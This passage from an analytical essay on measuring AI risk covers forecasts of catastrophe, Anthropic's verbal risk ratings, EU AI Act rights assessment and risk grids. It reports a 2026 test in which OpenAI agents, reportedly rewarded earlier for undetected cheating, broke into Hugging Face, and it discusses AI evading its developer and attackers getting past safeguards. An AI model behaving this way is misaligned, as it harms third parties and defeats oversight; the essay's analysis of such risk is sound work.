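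The two people could learn much more from an earlier event that they disagree about. If the first gives a 15 percent chance that an AI system will evade its developer for a month by 2029, and the second gives 60 percent, such an escape would favour the second person's view by 4 to 1, while no escape by then would favour the first's by about 2 to 1. But this test requires them to disagree about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. People with very different views about 2100 may therefore have similar expectations for the next three years.

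### Decisions that depend on a disputed probability

Collman and colleagues, who want developers to publish their probabilities, argue that a decision to go ahead implies one anyway. A doctoral researcher made a related point in a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. People care about p(doom) because it affects what they would give up to reduce the risk, so the researcher would start with the decision and work out at what probability it changes. If a policy costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of a risk whose harm is *H*, it is worth adopting when the probability exceeds

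$$p^* = \frac{C}{r \times H}$$

At Righetti's figure of about 8 million dollars per death, and with a population of 8 billion, *H* is about 64 quadrillion dollars. A policy that costs 1 trillion dollars and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the probability exceeds about 0.016 percent. The superforecasters, the AI experts, Hinton and Hubinger all give higher probabilities, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision. If the policy costs 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year of the world's output, the threshold rises to 1.6 percent. That lies between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts', so whether the policy is worthwhile depends on which group's estimate is used.

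Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because the harm is so large that the calculation can justify almost anything. Even at a probability of one in a million, removing a tenth of the risk would be worth 6.4 billion dollars. They also think that a government must be able to explain a costly policy to the people who pay for it, and that it can't do so with an unexplained guess. These objections apply more strongly to a halt on AI development than to cheaper measures, such as better monitoring, that are worth having over a wide range of probabilities.

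The formula also requires a value for *r*, which may be as uncertain as the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI would probably increase the risk, which would make *r* negative. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently claim that a policy increases it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions need more justification than inaction does. But people who expect a catastrophe won't accept inaction as a neutral starting point, and no estimate of the probability will settle that disagreement.

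Others defend subjective probabilities because they have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 10 percent probability to human extinction within ten years must give at least as much to extinction within thirty years, and at least as much to the death of a tenth of humanity within ten. A participant in the tournament recalled colleagues who broke such rules by giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Writing the numbers down made the inconsistency visible. However, two people can both be consistent even if one puts the risk at one in a million and the other at one in three.

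Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that unique events can have probabilities. But they claim that these estimates are too poorly supported for a government to act on, and that a better method could in theory change this.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic describes the risk from its own models in words. In February 2026 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". By sabotage it meant actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, so the rating excludes harm that people deliberately cause with the model. In August, Axios reports, the company raised its broader rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

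Hubinger's estimate is consistent with these ratings because the company rated models it already had, while he made a forecast about models that may exist by 2036. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

Anthropic supports its ratings with an argument. Its February *Risk Report* first sets out what to expect before testing the model, based on the behaviour of earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model even on purpose. It then turns to the tests before release, which pointed to no dangerous and coherent hidden goals, though the report acknowledges limited misalignment in particular contexts.

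Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Opus 5, partly by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) begins by stating that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as "very low" risk, and that it has no new worrying properties. This is a reasonable way to assess a similar model, but it can only show that Opus 5 is about as safe as Fable 5, so if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it is probably wrong about Opus 5 too.

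Comparisons can also hide a gradual increase. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes alignment risk as "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". If each new model is 1.5 times as risky as the one before, the risk grows 58-fold after ten models. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor may never see a reason to change its label, although Anthropic did change its label in August.

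Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. One outside reader rewrote one of Anthropic's arguments as an equation that multiplies three terms for each type of misalignment, most of them rated as some version of "low". The product of three low terms is 1 in 8,000 if "low" means 5 percent and 1 in a billion if it means 0.1 percent, so a 50-fold difference in the meaning of "low" becomes a 125,000-fold difference in the result.

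People read such words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, gave an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When a reader asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 percent. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers attached widely different numbers to the same phrase from the UN climate panel's verbal scale, even when they could look up the official definitions.

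Kent's solution was to assign a range of percentages to each phrase. The lowest phrase above impossibility, "almost certainly not", stood for about 7 percent, give or take 5. Hubinger's 10 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent would both fall in that range, and the superforecasters' estimate would fall below it. A scale for AI would need labels for 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on, because a difference between these levels could change a decision.

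People can also misread numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that forecasters turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But because Khan gave a number, her listeners could see that they disagreed with her about what counts as optimism. If she had called the risk "low", they might have thought she agreed with them.

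### Models of a catastrophe nobody has seen

SaferAI, which estimated cyber losses in dollars, is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. Such an approach can still rule out some scenarios. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 study in which the research organisation RAND looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. It could not rule out the secret production of extremely strong greenhouse gases. The essay questions whether an AI able to take over enough industry to make those gases would be unable to build more warheads. The essay can object to this specific step because RAND described the whole path.

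Others have tried simulation. A technology manager from the finance industry built a Monte Carlo model of loss of control as a project for a course on AI safety. It gives a score *D* to an AI system's dangerous abilities and a score *R* to the measures that protect people from them. It then converts the difference into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(D - R - T)}}$$

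*T* sets where the risk starts to rise quickly, and *k* sets how steeply it rises. The ability scores came from Google DeepMind's tests, but the builder chose the weights and the protection scores. With the abilities of the time, the median result of 10,000 runs was 1 in 60 million. With higher ability scores and the same protection, the median was 14.5 percent, and individual runs ranged from 1 to 81 percent.

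The odds had risen about ten-million-fold. If *k* had been half as large, the same change in the scores would have raised them only about 3,200-fold. The tests can't be used to determine *k*, which expresses how quickly danger grows with ability, and much of the disagreement is about that relationship. The builder presented the model as an illustration and warned that the inputs were subjective. The model helps show which assumptions matter, but people shouldn't compare its results with the failure rates of reactors.

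Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, focuses on how uncertain the inputs are. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, but he warns that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by factors of a hundred or more. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires three steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent. The average risk is about 1.7 percent, but the risk is 12.5 percent in one case out of eight, when all three chances are high, and 0.25 percent or less in the other seven.

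Bates stresses that we probably live in one of the safer worlds. That is useful to know, but a government that wants to estimate expected harm still needs the average across all the worlds, and in the example that average comes almost entirely from the one dangerous world. The government's best investment may be research into which world we live in.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. That is a 58 percent rate of behaviour that nobody had asked for, and it is based on a count, unlike the extinction estimates.

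The test result is still a poor guide to how often such attacks will happen. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so they were not 1,200 independent trials. If one agent found a way in and told the others, the right count may be closer to one incident in one test. A researcher who wanted a rate that applies elsewhere would have to repeat the whole test many times, both with agents that cannot communicate and with groups that can.

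For incidents outside controlled tests, even the total number of agent tasks is usually missing. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026. But if, for example, incidents rose from 5 to 20 while the number of tasks agents carried out grew tenfold, the rate per task would have fallen by 60 percent. Developers may also be finding more incidents because they are looking harder. Waymo's crash rate can be interpreted because the company publishes how many miles its cars drive. AI developers would have to publish the equivalent, such as the number of agent tasks and the share they monitored.

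With a reliable incident rate, analysts might try to extrapolate from small events to large ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. Suppose that AI agents cause 100 incidents a year that each cost at least a million dollars, and that each tenfold increase in cost makes incidents ten times rarer. An incident costing a trillion dollars would then happen once in 10,000 years. If each tenfold increase makes them only five times rarer, it would happen about once in 156 years. Analysts can't reliably tell which pattern holds from a few years of small incidents.

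The slope may also change, because next year's AI systems will differ from today's, whereas small and large asteroids obey the same physics. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

Incidents can still be used to revise a probability, even though they don't supply the initial one. Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance to the view that AI developers are heading for a permanent loss of control. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face was twice as likely to have happened by now if that view is right than if it is wrong, the probability should rise to about 9.5 percent. If the attack was equally likely either way, the probability should stay at 5 percent.

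The Breakthrough Journal article implies a ratio close to one. It argues that the agents had earned rewards for undetected cheating in training, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and a huge computing budget, switched off its usual safeguards, and put weak barriers around the test. The article concludes that an attack under those conditions reveals little about products in ordinary use. Someone more worried could answer that a company with every reason to be careful created those conditions by mistake and may do so again with a stronger model. Researchers could test part of this by restoring one safeguard at a time and counting how many groups of agents still attack.

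## Fundamental rights: whether harm to them has a size

People who disagree about the chance of human extinction agree that it would be a catastrophe. With fundamental rights, the frequency of harm is often easier to establish than its severity. An employer can count how many women its hiring software rejects, but lawyers disagree about whether an unfair rejection has a size that could go into a risk estimate. If it doesn't, nobody can fill in the damage *x* in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, and the objection that no metric works across domains is correct at least for fundamental rights.

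### What the AI Act asks people to judge

Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is how engineers think about unsafe products. But the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and those rights include dignity, free expression, non-discrimination and a fair trial. Anyone assessing risk under the Act must therefore apply the same formula to an unfair trial as to a broken arm.

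Legislators made many of these judgments themselves. They banned some uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions, and listed high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and assistance for judges. Providers of high-risk systems must meet a set of requirements, while most other systems remain unregulated. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point to three articles under which someone still has to assess the risk:

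| Article | Who judges | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Companies that provide or use a system listed in Annex III | Whether it poses no significant risk and can escape the high-risk requirements |
| 7 | The European Commission | Whether a use it wants to add to the list is at least as risky as those already there |
| 9 | Companies responsible for a high-risk system | Whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable |

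Software that only detects duplicate job applications might qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). Like the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the law requires people to consider probability and severity but doesn't specify a method. Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in any Commission document, from the 2021 impact assessment to the 2025 guidelines. Companies also have little practice to learn from, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

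A wrong risk estimate can matter more under the AI Act than under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Under the GDPR, assessing risk is meant to help organisations comply better, whereas the AI Act uses risk to determine which systems to regulate (Gellert, 2021, *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*). A company that underestimates its risk under the AI Act may therefore escape most of its duties.

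### Wrongs without degrees

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to apply this kind of formula to rights. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, point out that ordinary risk assessment starts from a unit of loss. If a chemical that purifies a lake has a 20 percent chance of killing each of the 100 fish in it, we expect to lose 20 fish. Rights have no such unit. Yeung and Bygrave describe them as moral boundaries, and anyone who crosses one without justification commits a serious wrong, even if the victim suffers no tangible loss.

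They accept that some violations are deliberate, that some affect whole populations, and that reading five years of someone's diaries is a bigger intrusion than reading one letter. But they deny that we can use these differences to rank violations in any simple way from trivial to serious, because in their view every violation is serious.

This shows that no violation is trivial, but violations could still differ in size. No murder is trivial, and two murders are still worse than one. Yeung and Bygrave themselves would use risk assessment in borderline cases, where it is unclear whether a practice violates a right, and would demand stricter safeguards as the probability and severity rise. They would forbid clear violations outright, such as a home assistant that records everything a family says in order to target advertising.

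On this reading, part of the probability is about the law. Courts decide many cases, so researchers could check whether a lawyer's estimates are well calibrated, which they can't do for forecasts of extinction. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, object that companies can't wait for the courts. They also think Yeung and Bygrave give assessors too little guidance beyond how closely a practice resembles a clear violation.

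Others object to regulating AI through risk even where the risk can be measured. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that this kind of regulation works best for quantifiable harms. She also thinks it encourages regulators to fix a technology when they should ask whether it should be used at all, and that it usually does little to compensate the people harmed. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the GDPR's focus on rights. Ebers, by contrast, supports risk-based regulation in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and objects that important parts of the Act do not follow it.

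Better measurement would not fix the problem Kaminski raises about compensation. A risk estimate averages over many people, but each person has a right of their own. If software wrongs one job applicant in 10,000, a regulator may reasonably call the risk low and spend its money elsewhere. Fair treatment of the other 9,999 does not weaken that applicant's complaint. The estimate can help the regulator set priorities, but the applicant still needs a way to challenge the decision.

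### Interference by degrees

Malgieri and Santos think that severity can and should be measured, as long as assessors measure the right thing. A court may have to decide yes or no whether a right was violated, but interference with a right varies in degree. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there interferes more, filming them through their living room window more still, and filming them in the toilet most of all. At some point in this range, a court will find a violation.

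Courts already assess how serious an interference with fundamental rights is. In a 2020 case about communications data, the EU's highest court required judges to measure that seriousness and to check that the public interest behind the interference is important enough to justify it. But judges do this in words, and their rulings establish that one interference is worse than another, not how much worse.

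Courts do use numbers when they award damages. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay 400 euros to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully sent to a third country. That sum is what the Commission owed the claimant, not a price for the right. If it were a price, the Commission would be free to send anyone's data abroad whenever doing so was worth more than 400 euros to it. When the Commission prepared the AI Act, it concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

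Malgieri and Santos propose instead to rate severity as low, medium or high on a list of criteria. Some come from the law, such as how long an infringement lasts and whether it is reversible. Some concern how serious the infringement seems to society, to the groups affected and to individuals. The rest describe what happens in people's lives, including lost money, lost time, damage to health and the number of people affected. They don't add up the ratings, because they think a person has to judge the case as a whole.

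Perceptions are the least reliable of these criteria. Malgieri and Santos mention users who feel safe because a platform claims to anonymise their data, although others could still identify them. These users would rate a real interference as harmless. They also mention users who believe a platform is hiding their posts when the posts are merely unpopular. Such users would rate an interference as serious when none had occurred. Perceptions are still evidence of how humiliating or frightening people find a practice, which an outside expert may misjudge.

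### What hiring software allows people to count

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs at a company, and its software selects 300 of the women and 500 of the men for interview. (The figures are invented.) The selection rates are 30 and 50 percent, and

$$\frac{30\%}{50\%} = 0.6$$

Under a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination against the group with the lower rate. If only ten women and ten men had applied, selecting three women and five men could easily have been luck, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap among 2,000 applicants. Any two teams with the same records will calculate the same ratio, whereas few of the estimates for biological attacks or loss of control could be reproduced this way.

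But the ratio is only one measure of fairness. Suppose the company considers 250 of the women and 500 of the men suitable for the job, and in both groups the software selects 90 percent of the suitable applicants and 10 percent of the others. These rates produce the 300 women and 500 men.

| Measure of fairness | Women | Men | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 50% | The software disadvantages women |
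| Share of suitable applicants selected | 90% | 90% | The software treats both groups alike |
| Share of selected applicants who are suitable | 75% | 90% | The software is more lenient towards women |

The company can't fix this by improving the software. To select 400 people from each group, it would have to invite at least 150 unsuitable women and turn away at least 100 suitable men. If the groups contain different shares of suitable applicants, software that selects the same share of each group must treat equally suitable women and men differently, unless it ignores suitability altogether.

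Someone must therefore decide which measure matters, which depends partly on what "suitable" means. If the company judges suitability by who was promoted in the past, and its managers used to pass over women, then the figure of 250 reflects that discrimination. The equal rates in the second row would then show only that the software applies the managers' prejudice consistently.

The ratio also doesn't show how serious the wrong is. If the software had selected 3 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men, the ratio would again be 0.6, but the gap would be 20 people instead of 200. The ratio doesn't distinguish a weekend job from a career, or one company's software from a product that every employer in the industry uses, which could reject the same people everywhere. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but like an AI developer's capability threshold, it isn't an estimate of harm.

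### A score for each right

A semi-quantitative method can help assess how grave a harm to a right would be. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, combines likelihood and severity into a risk index for each right. Malgieri and Santos explain that in his method, experts judge severity by the harm's intensity, consequences and duration, and by the effort needed to overcome or reverse it.

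For the hiring software, a panel might rate the risk to non-discrimination as high, because the gap is large and rejected applicants rarely learn enough to challenge the decision. It might rate the risk to data protection as medium and the risk to free expression as low. If the company then has a recruiter review every rejection, the panel scores the system again to see which right still needs attention.

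Mantelero's method treats the rights as independent, which spares assessors from deciding how many breaches of privacy equal one act of discrimination. But harms to different rights often make one another worse. An applicant who can't find out why the software rejected her has more trouble proving discrimination, so the loss of an effective remedy adds to the harm of the discrimination. Malgieri and Santos treat simultaneous infringements as a reason to rate severity higher, and scoring each right separately could miss this added severity.

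The method also assumes that experts who know the case law will give similar ratings. Mantelero accepts that they can produce only a range of risk, not a precise measurement. Malgieri and Santos complain that terms such as "gravity" and "intensity" are little more than synonyms for severity, so two experts could use them differently without noticing. Researchers could test whether experts agree by giving several panels the same description of a system and comparing their scores. This would cost far less than training beginners in a laboratory.

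Other researchers try to make the reasoning repeatable without a score. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) divides a broad scenario, such as police use of AI, into narrower ones, such as facial recognition and the evaluation of evidence. For each, the assessor identifies the rights at stake and resolves conflicts between them by legal argument, which new facts can overturn. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) offers a decision tree for very large online platforms and search engines that tests whether an interference is justified and rates its severity in three tiers. If two assessors reach different conclusions, an auditor could use such a tree to find the branch where they first disagreed.

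### Probability, severity and their combination

Gasiola and colleagues argue that people can quantify risks to rights if they first recognise that the AI Act requires a balance of interests. In the first of two steps, the assessor weighs the possible harm to rights against the purpose of the system. For example, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions but makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, because these are better reasons for an interference that may be just as great.

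The second step is to compare what regulation would achieve with what it would cost companies and authorities. Legislators can ban a system, impose requirements or accept the risk. Gasiola and colleagues would choose the lowest risk category that keeps the overall balance acceptable. This comparison explains why a risky system may remain legal, but it requires weighing benefits and costs against harm to rights, which again raises the question of what units to use.

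Even the probability of harm is ambiguous, because it depends on which event is counted. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 10,000 because of a disability, and processes 200,000 applications a year. The chance of harm is 0.01 percent for each application, but the system would wrong 20 people a year on average, and the chance that it wrongs at least one person in a year is nearly 100 percent. Gasiola and colleagues give the similar example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly but may do serious harm together.

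For severity, they suggest ranking interferences instead of measuring them in euros. When a court decides, for example, that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it reveals part of a ranking that researchers could piece together from many rulings. They hope that combining this ranking with a coarse scale would be enough. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one interference is than another. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 2 and 1. To choose between such scores, researchers would need judgments about gambles, such as whether a certain breach of privacy is worse than a 10 percent chance of a wrongful conviction, and courts rarely rule on those.

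The distances matter when assessors multiply severity by probability. The scores below are invented:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Severity | 3 | 20 |
| Probability × severity | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rank by product | First | Second |
| Rank by severity first | Second | First |

If another expert gives B a severity of 40, both experts still rank B's harm as worse than A's, but B's product is now 0.4, so B ranks first by product as well. The ranking by product therefore depends on how much worse B's harm is than A's, which nobody knows how to measure.

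Gasiola and colleagues favour this second approach, which they call severity-first. A regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probabilities only for the systems above it. With a threshold of 10, the regulator would examine B and spend no money estimating A's probability. If B's harm then proved extremely unlikely, the regulator could move B to a lower category.

They think the AI Act already works this way, and they cite the ban on police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, which applies, with some exceptions, however likely the harm is. The ban is weaker evidence than it looks, because cameras that scan a crowd interfere with the privacy of everyone who walks past. The probability of harm is therefore close to 1, and a regulator who multiplied probability by severity would probably want a ban too. Annex III supports their reading better, because legislators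 first listed uses with grave effects and then allowed exemptions for systems that pose no significant risk.

Putting severity first may mean that frequent small harms never receive attention. California's SB 53 has a similar gap because it covers only single incidents. Whether A's harm is overlooked depends on how assessors define severity. The harm is minor if they consider one user, but if they include the number of people affected, as Malgieri and Santos do, a system with millions of users might pass the threshold.

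### Risk hacking

Companies will make many of these choices themselves, and they have a reason to prefer the ones that make their systems look safe. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". The provider of the hiring system above could report a 0.01 percent chance of harm per application instead of 20 people a year. It could count only lost wages as severity and leave out the humiliation. It could also multiply the two numbers, so that a low probability offsets a grave harm. A lawyer could defend each choice on its own, but together the choices could make the risk look acceptable.

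A company that estimates probability only from the harms it has observed can even get an estimate of zero by checking nothing. A regulator could reverse this incentive by requiring the company to report the highest rate its data can't rule out, so that it would have to collect more data to report a lower risk. By the rule of three, a company that has reviewed 30 decisions without finding discrimination can rule out only rates above about 10 percent, while one that has reviewed 3,000 can rule out rates above about 0.1 percent.

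Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, without claiming that any one of them is correct. This would prevent a company from publishing only its most flattering estimate. Yeung and Bygrave's account of self-assessment under the GDPR suggests that such outside requirements are necessary. They fear that companies will treat self-assessment as box-ticking, and note that before the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators relied on banks' internal controls and wrongly assumed that the banks shared their interests.

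A fixed method would not solve the problem, because companies can also change their behaviour to suit the measure. Yeung and Bygrave mention Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. The company with the hiring software could raise its ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by inviting another 100 women to interview and rejecting them all. A regulator would notice this if it also counted job offers.

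## Comparing risks across domains on one scale

A government with one safety budget has to divide it among fraud, epidemics, loss of control and discrimination, whether or not anyone can measure them all on one scale. The objection that no metric works across such different domains combines three claims: the harms have different units, the evidence differs in quality, and some harms cannot be quantified. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own answer.

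### Dollars and deaths

Suppose one AI risk costs its victims $2 billion a year and another causes 100 expected deaths a year. To say which is bigger, an assessor needs an exchange rate between money and deaths.

| Value of one life | 100 deaths count as | Bigger risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | The financial loss |
| $20 million | $2 billion | Neither |
| $30 million | $3 billion | The deaths |

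A loss of *L* dollars and a toll of *D* deaths rank equal when the value of a life is

$$v^* = \frac{L}{D}$$

SB 53's limits would imply the $20 million rate if legislators had meant the harms at those limits to be equally bad. At Righetti's rate of about $8 million, the financial loss would rank first.

Economists usually infer an exchange rate between money and deaths from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. The $10 million is not a measure of what any particular person's life is worth. Poor people can't pay as much for safety as rich people, so a rate based on payments would give less weight to deaths in poor countries. People's choices about small risks are also weak evidence of what they would give up to prevent a catastrophe that kills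 millions.

Assessors can often rank two risks without a precise rate. If the financial loss were $20 million instead of $2 billion, the two risks would tie at $200,000 per life. That is far below any of the rates above, so the risk to life would rank first. If one risk is worse in both deaths and dollars, the assessor needs no rate. The choice of rate matters only when the two risks tie at a rate that reasonable people might choose.

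A decision-maker can also look at both figures without converting them, but the decision will still imply a limit on the conversion rate. Suppose an agency can spend $100 million either on preventing $150 million in fraud or on preventing 10 deaths. If it chooses to prevent the fraud, it acts as though a life were worth less than $15 million. If it states its rate beforehand, other people can challenge that rate.

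### Strong and weak evidence in one ranking

Two estimates in the same unit may rest on very different evidence. The invented fraud agency forecast losses of $250 million to $1.4 billion. If a major epidemic kills 100,000 people, the lower and upper quartile forecasts from Parry and colleagues' panel imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is $50 million to $10 billion. The epidemic range contains the whole fraud range, so nobody can say which risk is bigger. The comparison is still useful because it shows that only better evidence about epidemics could settle the ranking.

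Rankings based on best guesses also tend to put poorly measured risks at the top. Suppose ten risks each really cost $1 billion a year. Analysts estimate five from good records, to within 10 percent, and five from opinion, to within a factor of ten. The top-ranked risk will very probably be one they estimated from opinion. A planner who always funds the top-ranked risk will therefore tend to fund risks that the analysts measured badly and overestimated. Analysts can correct for this by moving weak estimates towards a typical value, but for a risk without precedent they have to guess what is typical.

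Comparing estimates of uplift also requires a common baseline. Murray and colleagues compared criminals who use AI with criminals who don't, Hong and colleagues compared beginners using AI with beginners using only the internet, and Reflection compared its model with a rival's. Because these baselines differ, ranking the results against each other would be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the choice of baseline as an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

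Evidence is stronger for some risks than for others, which is a good reason to show a range and a source beside every estimate. Replacing the numbers with words would make this difference harder to notice, because an agency could rate both fraud and epidemics "high" without showing that the evidence for them is unequal.

### Harms that resist numbers

Yeung and Bygrave say there is no simple way to rank rights violations. If they are correct, an assessor who adds up the other harms in effect counts these violations as zero.

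One solution is to treat rights as limits. A city that wants software to detect benefit fraud could reject any product that unlawfully profiles claimants, however much money it saves, and compare the remaining products by cost. This works for clear violations. But any system that makes decisions about people has some chance of wronging someone, so rejecting every product with a chance above zero would leave none. The city has to decide what chance it will accept, which again requires numbers, at least for probability.

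Such harms therefore rule out a single total that includes everything, but not separate estimates of fraud in dollars and epidemics in deaths.

### A common scale for all AI harms

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to cover every domain with one set of tables. They gave up some depth to do this, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. An assessor gives each scenario a severity level and a probability band, then looks up the combination in a grid to get a risk rating from 0 to 9.

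| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion |

Wisakanto and colleagues set the cut-offs for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55) and rounding the results. They wanted levels that widen quickly because harm from AI can spread through society, but the exact cut-offs are a convention.

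At four of the six levels, the table values a life at $10 million. The $40 billion at level 4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion. The same rate can't hold at level 6, where it would give $5 quadrillion, more than the value of everything people own. The table also equates one death with 300 people out of work for at least a year. It describes other harms only in words, such as a major oil spill in a sensitive marine environment, which is at level 2 alongside 20 deaths.

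Most of the probability bands span a factor of ten. To see how the method works, suppose that criminals might use an AI model to black out a region in winter, killing about 100 people. The assessor estimates each step for the coming year, given that the steps before it have happened (the figures are invented):

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model is capable enough | 0.5 |
| Criminals try to use it for this | 0.2 |
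| They get past its safeguards | 0.3 |
| The attack succeeds | 0.2 |

The product is 0.006, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. 100 deaths is severity level 2, so the rating on the grid is 4. The estimate for the safeguards might come from a test in which hired attackers got past them 30 percent of the time. The assessor would have to judge how closely the test resembled a real attack, and would write down the evidence and assumptions for every step.

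Without safeguards, the probability would be 0.02 and the rating 5. If the developer improved the safeguards so that only 10 percent of attempts got past them, the risk would fall by two thirds, but the rating would still be 4. A developer that looked only at the rating might think the improvement had made no difference.

The grid can also be applied to estimates from other domains. The table assumes that the epidemic would kill fewer than 3.5 million people.

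| Risk | Chance in a year | Severity level | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds $400 million to fraud losses (invented) | Nearly certain | 2 | 5 |
| Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, specialists' median | 0.3% | 4 | 6 |
| The same, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 4 | 7 |
| AI causes human extinction, superforecasters | 0.005% | 6 | 7 |
| The same, AI experts | 0.04% | 6 | 8 |
| The same, Hubinger | Over 1% | 6 | 9 |

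The order looks reasonable, but the ratings compress large differences. The 200-fold gap between Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' becomes two points on the scale. Two risks are rated 7, although one means at least 1,500 expected deaths a year and the other about 400,000.

Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors file harms to human rights, such as discrimination, under their categories, but the severity table has no row for them. If hiring software unfairly kept 200 women out of work for a year, assessors using the table would count only the 200 unemployed people, fewer than the 300 needed for level 1, and not the discrimination itself.

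Some examples meant to help assessors judge probabilities are in the wrong band. The probability table uses rolling a double six three times in a row to illustrate a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the true chance is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who thought an attack was about as likely as those rolls would place it two bands too high.

The method rates a whole AI system by its highest-rated scenario. This prevents many mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, as they would in an average. But a system with one scenario rated 6 gets the same overall rating as a system with fifty of them, even though the second system's expected harm may be fifty times higher. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single figure loses critical information, so they also count the scenarios in each cell of the grid and report separate results for six areas, including public health and governance.

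Teams also use the highest estimate that remains after members discuss their differences. Suppose each assessor independently has a 20 percent chance of rating a scenario too high. If discussion corrects none of these errors, a team of five will rate it too high 67 percent of the time. The method records whether a team or one person did the assessment, and readers should check this before comparing two systems.

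### Why grids put risks in the wrong order

A risk matrix is a grid that combines probability and severity bands. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

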